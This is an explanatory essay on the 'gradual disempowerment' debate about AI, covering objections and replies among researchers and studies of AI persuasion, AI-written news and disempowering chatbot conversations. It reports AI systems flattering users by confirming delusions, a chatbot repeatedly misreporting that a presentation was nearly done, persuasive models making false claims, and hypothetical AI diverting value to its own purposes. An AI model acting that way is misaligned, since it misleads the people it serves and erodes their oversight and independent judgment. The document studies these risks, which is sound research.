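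The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had made a related objection on LessWrong soon after the paper appeared. He argued that if AI systems were truly aligned with individual users, the outcome would not be existential, meaning that humanity would not permanently lose its future. People would ask their AI systems about the consequences of a proposed way of running a company or government, and would reject one that left them powerless, just as shareholders do not usually vote to give up their influence.

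Duvenaud agreed that truthful advisers might be enough, but asked why political leaders so regularly appoint or listen to bad ones today. Davidson liked the point, and thought advisers were more likely to give enough warning of a future in which everyone died than of one that was much worse than it could have been. Truthful advice would therefore protect people better against absolute disempowerment than against relative disempowerment.

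Ordinary users may also have little choice about whom to trust. Duvenaud expects people to hear that AI systems are biased and still find them the most trustworthy source available. He compares them to Wikipedia, which he considers biased on many political topics but still the best source for anyone who does not know an expert. Such trust is sensible, but it would let a bias shared by most AI systems reach nearly everyone.

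Krueger replied that people can understand a bad deal and still take it. A leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for giving an AI system unrestricted control afterwards. Once some leaders had taken such a deal, others would need to match their short-term strength to survive. Davidson answered that this assumes misaligned AI, because a leader with aligned AI could hand over to a system that would keep representing the leader's interests. Krueger denied that the argument depends on misalignment, but also raised a deeper worry that safe AI might perform much worse than unsafe AI. Competition would then stop people from using a solution they already had.

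Duvenaud is less sure about this than Krueger. He thinks it depends on whether cooperation problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes smarter together. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. They might also try to outdo one another with binding threats, or the states with weaker diplomats might refuse any complicated treaty for fear of a trick.

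Part of the disagreement is over what it means to solve alignment. Kulveit says the paper's argument holds even if AI does what its developers want and approve of, and settles conflicts between their wishes in a way that is not egregiously bad, but would not hold if AI carried out what humanity as a whole would want after full reflection. Davidson replied that even with the weaker kind of alignment, he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

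### Systems that lean on one another

Kulveit answered objections like Greenblatt's in a February 2025 LessWrong post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. In a shell game, a trickster moves a pea between cups so that it is never under the one the player lifts. Kulveit thinks people often move the hard part of the problem in the same way. When asked what will keep the economy serving people, they point to the state, and when asked about the state, they point to something else or trust future AI to work it out.

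Davidson's argument is open to the same complaint. It relies on human wealth to keep people in control of culture, but wealth depends on property rights, which depend on the state, which depends on what officials and voters believe, and those beliefs are part of culture. Kulveit says that relying on property and taxes makes people more dependent on the state, while Davidson thinks property already depends entirely on the state. Duvenaud answers that people who can work survive the loss of their savings, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve.

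Davidson, however, asked why the economy, the state and culture, which depend on one another and start in good order, would not keep one another that way. Krueger saw no reason why they could not all go wrong together, and worried most about the spread of the idea that people should give AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible. A company whose managers believed this might automate sooner and outgrow its rivals, and its success would then make the belief look wise.

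Davidson conceded that ordinary competition would probably shift culture in favour of handing power to AI, even if people kept their wealth. He still thinks this is dangerous only if the AI is sufficiently misaligned. But his concession undermines much of the demand-side argument, because rich consumers could come to want the handover that their wealth was supposed to prevent.

### Davidson's best case for the paper

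Davidson also tried to build the most convincing version of the paper's argument. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies, spread across several rival powers, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt the leading companies' models for customers. None of the AI systems seeks power, but they are somewhat misaligned, and using them brings large competitive advantages. People adopt beliefs that make sense of what they are doing, such as that it is acceptable for an AI system to spend some resources on its own projects, even pointless ones, or that what happens in twenty years is not their concern.

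Most customers then prefer AI that plays down the danger. Firms sell them flattering and mildly addictive products, and developers drop research that would make those products look bad. States want to hear that their rivalry is justified. Some people still ask for truthful AI, but others take their warnings as an attack. The popular systems are accurate wherever anyone can check, so few people are swayed by studies that find them misleading about the future. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that diverts more than 99% of the value it creates to its own purposes.

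A second version assumes that developers know how to align AI but choose not to make it truthful. A company that sells flattering AI may not want to admit, even to itself, that its AI flatters people, so its own staff and owners would also lack a truthful adviser. A few people could still have faithful AI systems invest for them, but if they owned less than 1% of the world's wealth, the majority could outvote them on how to use the rest.

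Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. AI has to be truthful about things people can check, and that truthfulness might carry over to things they can't. Employees would have strong reasons to want honest models, and companies could use such models internally even if customers disliked them. He also expects fewer people to hold power than the story requires, which would make a deal easier to reach.

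These are good reasons to expect that somebody would receive a warning, but weaker reasons to expect that the public would. In this story, customers have money and producers give them what they ask for, so the market forces that Davidson relies on elsewhere are working as he describes. But because people ask for reassurance, those forces no longer protect them.

### Whether handing over decisions is a loss

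Davidson thinks that refusing to hand decisions over to AI could be a grave mistake, whereas the argument so far has treated handing them over as something to avoid. He says people are often selfish and closed-minded, and he compares letting them make the big decisions in a world of aligned superintelligence to letting a ten-year-old do it. He also doesn't mind if people need AI to explain much of their culture to them. He cares whether the decisions are good for people and are the ones they would have wanted.

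Kulveit asked whom the AI would be aligned with. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, officials will approve decisions that they do not really make. If it serves the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship. Davidson wondered why officials would not foresee the first outcome and change the AI's goals. He also wondered why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal aims, which include protecting its people. Duvenaud expects the goals to be more muddled. He imagines rival factions editing a government AI's instructions until it mainly serves the growth of one power structure.

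In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers this a major danger even if more sudden disasters are avoided, and he knows of no good solution. Others would welcome AI systems as people who deserve a share of control. Duvenaud asked one of them whether this meant surrendering in advance to whoever takes over, and added, "If so, can I have all your stuff?" He agreed that the view would become more popular, but expected that most of its supporters by then would not be human.

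Whether delegating to AI is a loss also depends on what people delegate. A single task is fairly safe to delegate because the person can still judge the result independently, as when a passenger checks that a self-driving car has reached the right address. Someone who lets AI systems choose the news, explain it and discuss it with them afterwards has less to judge the result against, and may approve of it partly because of values those systems taught them.

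The dispute between Davidson and Kulveit therefore depends on whether people's preferences are independent enough of AI-made culture to restrain it. Some of them probably are. People don't learn to dislike hunger from culture, and most parents would resist a culture that was visibly killing their children. But people get their ideas of status, justice and what they owe the future largely from one another, and those preferences are the most likely to change if AI systems take over most of that conversation.

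## Whether people would notice and resist

Davidson thinks a slow loss of influence would give people time to notice and reverse it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, goes further and argues that people would probably fight it, as they have often fought disruptive technologies. On this view, Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that make the danger worse but none that hold it back. In their scenario, companies use their profits from AI to push for more of it, while people remain "relatively static onlookers" who never become alarmed and organise against it.

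How people respond to a technology depends on what they believe it is doing. Jedlička borrows the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a financially sound bank that fails because its customers think it is failing and withdraw their money. Fear of AI could instead prevent the feared outcome, because if enough people expect to lose influence, they may act in time to keep it. Jedlička calls a reaction strong enough to redirect AI's development a "social singularity" and thinks it could come before the technology that people fear.

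To resist, people have to organise. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, smashed the machines that threatened their wages. The government sent troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the industry went on mechanising. The Writers Guild of America, the union for film and television writers, did better in 2023. Its members struck for almost five months, partly over AI, and won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI or giving them AI-written material without telling them.

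Both groups were defending their jobs against a threat they could easily see. Someone whose opinions drift during pleasant conversations with an AI system has no such obvious loss to protest. The writers' contract also binds only the studios that signed it, so audiences can still watch AI-made videos from elsewhere.

Jedlička suggests that resistance could also come from reactance, which doesn't depend on jobs. Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened, as when a teenager wants to see a film more because a parent has forbidden it. AI systems that monitor people or tell them what to do could provoke the same urge. However, Jedlička also expects some people to bond with AI systems and defend them. Users already did this when they persuaded OpenAI to keep GPT-4o.

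Another objection is that the paper assumes AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and its welfare states may do more to soften the disruption. China's Communist Party controls both how companies deploy AI and what people can say about it. Jedlička therefore expects outcomes to differ between countries.

### The paper's answer

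The charge is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues write that people deliberately steer culture through education, criticism, content moderation and the promotion of particular values. They also propose countermeasures, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human participation, and norms against AI that is too autonomous. But they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more of AI's benefits a limit rules out, the more people stand to gain by evading it.

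"Gradual Disempowerment" also considers what happens if countries take different approaches to AI, and presents this as less reassuring than Jedlička does. If only some countries limit AI, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have lost the most influence. That is a serious problem for any country that wants to limit AI in its factories or its army. It matters less for culture, since a country could ban AI companions for children without falling far behind its rivals. It would be harder to keep out AI-made culture that its citizens seek from abroad.

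Jedlička is right that "Gradual Disempowerment" lists countermeasures without building them into its scenario. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people wouldn't notice and coordinate because pressure in one system weakens resistance in the others. That could happen, but companies that spend heavily on promoting AI might also cause a backlash. Neither paper estimates which effect would be stronger.

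People can also resist and fail. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect. Jedlička grants that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, or even permanently. Signs of an organised reaction have appeared within the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

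### Distortion in 1.5 million conversations

People can resist losing influence only if they can tell it is happening. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether individuals can tell. Two of its four authors did the research at Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, and the other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment".

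Researchers have studied situational disempowerment, meaning that a person has false beliefs, makes value judgments that are not their own, or acts against their own values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland. It might instead get the facts right but pressure them into putting the economy first when they care more about the forest. Or it might draft a public comment for them that doesn't express their view.

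Transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation could plausibly lead to distortion. They used 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings.

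The table combines their figures with rates from an Anthropic summary. The last column can exceed the one before it because the researchers also looked for signs of actual distortion in conversations with moderate potential.

| Kind of distortion | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
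| Value judgments | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | about 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | about 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but if people had 100 million chatbot conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about society and culture, but under 1% of those about software.

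In these conversations, Claude agreed too readily more often than it invented falsehoods, which it rarely did. It told people who believed they were being stalked that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED", or called someone's partner "toxic" after hearing one side. Users generally asked whether they were in the wrong or what to text back, and most accepted the answer. Some sent messages Claude had written and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

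Sharma and colleagues looked at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. Approval was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, partly because regret was one of the signs. But it was above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. People can often tell that a message doesn't sound like them, but a false belief feels the same as a true one. The ratings also count against Davidson's argument that customers will choose AI that is good for them.

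AI companies use people's preferences to train their models, so the researchers tested whether this training would encourage disempowering answers. They generated 360 prompts designed to invite such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a preference model, which scores answers during training, to select the highest-scoring ones. Disempowering answers were about as common among those selected as among the rest. On these prompts, at least, the scoring would neither make the problem much worse nor fix it.

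The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, especially from about June, but stayed below 10%. They don't know why. Anthropic had released new models shortly before June, but the rise continued gradually for months. Users may have become more comfortable discussing personal troubles. Or Claude may have made fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people sent feedback about those and other conversations made up more of the sample.

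The rates in the table are rough. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the figure for severe distortion of beliefs. On the other hand, someone who follows bad advice and never mentions it again leaves no sign of having done so in the transcript. The study also covers only one company's product, and it examines each conversation separately, so it cannot show how anyone's beliefs change over months.

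It also measures individuals rather than culture. If a million people each adopted a different false belief, the beliefs they share would barely change. Sharma and colleagues connect the two by arguing that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. Such teams might win because they are faster or more capable, even if their work expresses human values less faithfully. If one columnist writes one article a week and another publishes five that AI has drafted, readers will mostly see the second columnist's work, even if it doesn't quite say what that columnist thinks.

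The researchers cite some evidence for the first step, a 2023 experiment in which an opinionated AI writing assistant changed the opinions people expressed in their writing. They offer no evidence yet that such teams outcompete people who write alone. They also note that gradual disempowerment could happen without situational disempowerment. Someone may understand the world, know their own values and act on them, and still have no influence over society.

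### Users who feel more capable

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that daily chatbot users most often reported feeling more able to shape their own lives. The study covered 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025, using video diaries and two-hour interviews in homes and offices. One participant used AI to understand her son's autism well enough to judge whether his clinicians were any good.

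The chatbots' mistakes did little to put these users off. An American business owner whom the researchers call Rhonda asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to prepare the presentation herself. She kept using it because it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult.

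But participants rarely felt that AI gave them more power over institutions or over the technology itself. A German actor described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society. Others worried about becoming dependent or losing mental sharpness. They had noticed the risks that concern Kulveit and colleagues, but they generally did not plan to change how they used AI, because the benefits were immediate and they didn't think they could prevent the harms.

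Google funded the study and employs several of the researchers. The team deliberately recruited heavy users, and the findings rest mostly on participants' own accounts. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory, or that people may lose skills they will need later. Rhonda's escape from a cult sounds like a real gain in freedom. But feeling more capable does not show that someone's beliefs are undistorted, since the Claude users who adopted false beliefs were satisfied too.

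### How much of the news AI writes

Kulveit and colleagues proposed measuring changes in culture more directly by tracking how much widely consumed content AI creates, how common and deep people's relationships with AI are, and how well AI can persuade people or invent ideologies. Researchers have since produced figures that bear on AI's share of content and its power to persuade.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used an AI detector to check 186,000 articles published online by about 1,500 newspapers in summer 2025. The detector classed about 9% as partly or entirely AI-generated. AI text was more common in small local papers and in articles about weather or technology. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI text, and many of the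 flagged pieces carried the names of prominent public figures.

The 9% is a share of articles, not of readership, so a local weather report counts as much as a front-page story. Readers also can't infer much from it about who decided what the articles would say. A politician who has AI polish an opinion piece may still have chosen every argument in it. The opinion pieces are still more worrying than the weather reports because they are meant to change minds, and an assistant that supplies the arguments could influence many public figures in the same direction.

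Readers would have trouble resisting this influence, because few of them hear about it. The researchers checked by hand 200 of the articles that the detector flagged and found that 96.5% of the writers had not disclosed any use of AI. Flagged articles were also 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain made-up claims, so AI use may already be making the news less accurate.

### How well AI persuades

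In the largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. They measured how far people's agreement with a policy moved on a 100-point scale. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence added more, moving people by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive.

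The claims were often wrong, however. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods were probably a by-product, since telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Still, anyone who trains AI to win arguments may unintentionally spread false beliefs.

Some of the same researchers compared AI with elite debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 12.9. Eight hours of coaching, in which debaters could see what AI would have said in their place, did not close the gap. AI lost its advantage over the debaters only when the researchers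 made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. It normally produced almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

People were also poor at detecting falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had lied barely correlated with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Labels may not help much either, since the researchers note that earlier work has not found AI-written messages to be less persuasive when people know an AI wrote them. Davidson expects AI to be truthful about whatever people can check, but most people won't check dozens of claims in a 14-minute conversation.

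When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. A single conversation therefore does little lasting damage to anyone's independence, but repeated conversations might do more. In the 2025 study, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. At that rate, if someone had one conversation a month on the same subject, each moved them by 10 points, and the effects simply added up, they would eventually be almost 7 points from their original view just before each conversation and about 17 points just afterwards. The effects may not add up this way, but someone who discusses the news with the same AI system every day would have far more than one conversation a month.

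Both teams doubt that many people would have long political arguments with AI unless someone paid them. People also chose what the AI argued for in the experiments, so the results show that AI can strengthen human influence, not that it has replaced it. If rival campaigns used equally persuasive systems, much of the effect might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies behind those systems could still give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for.
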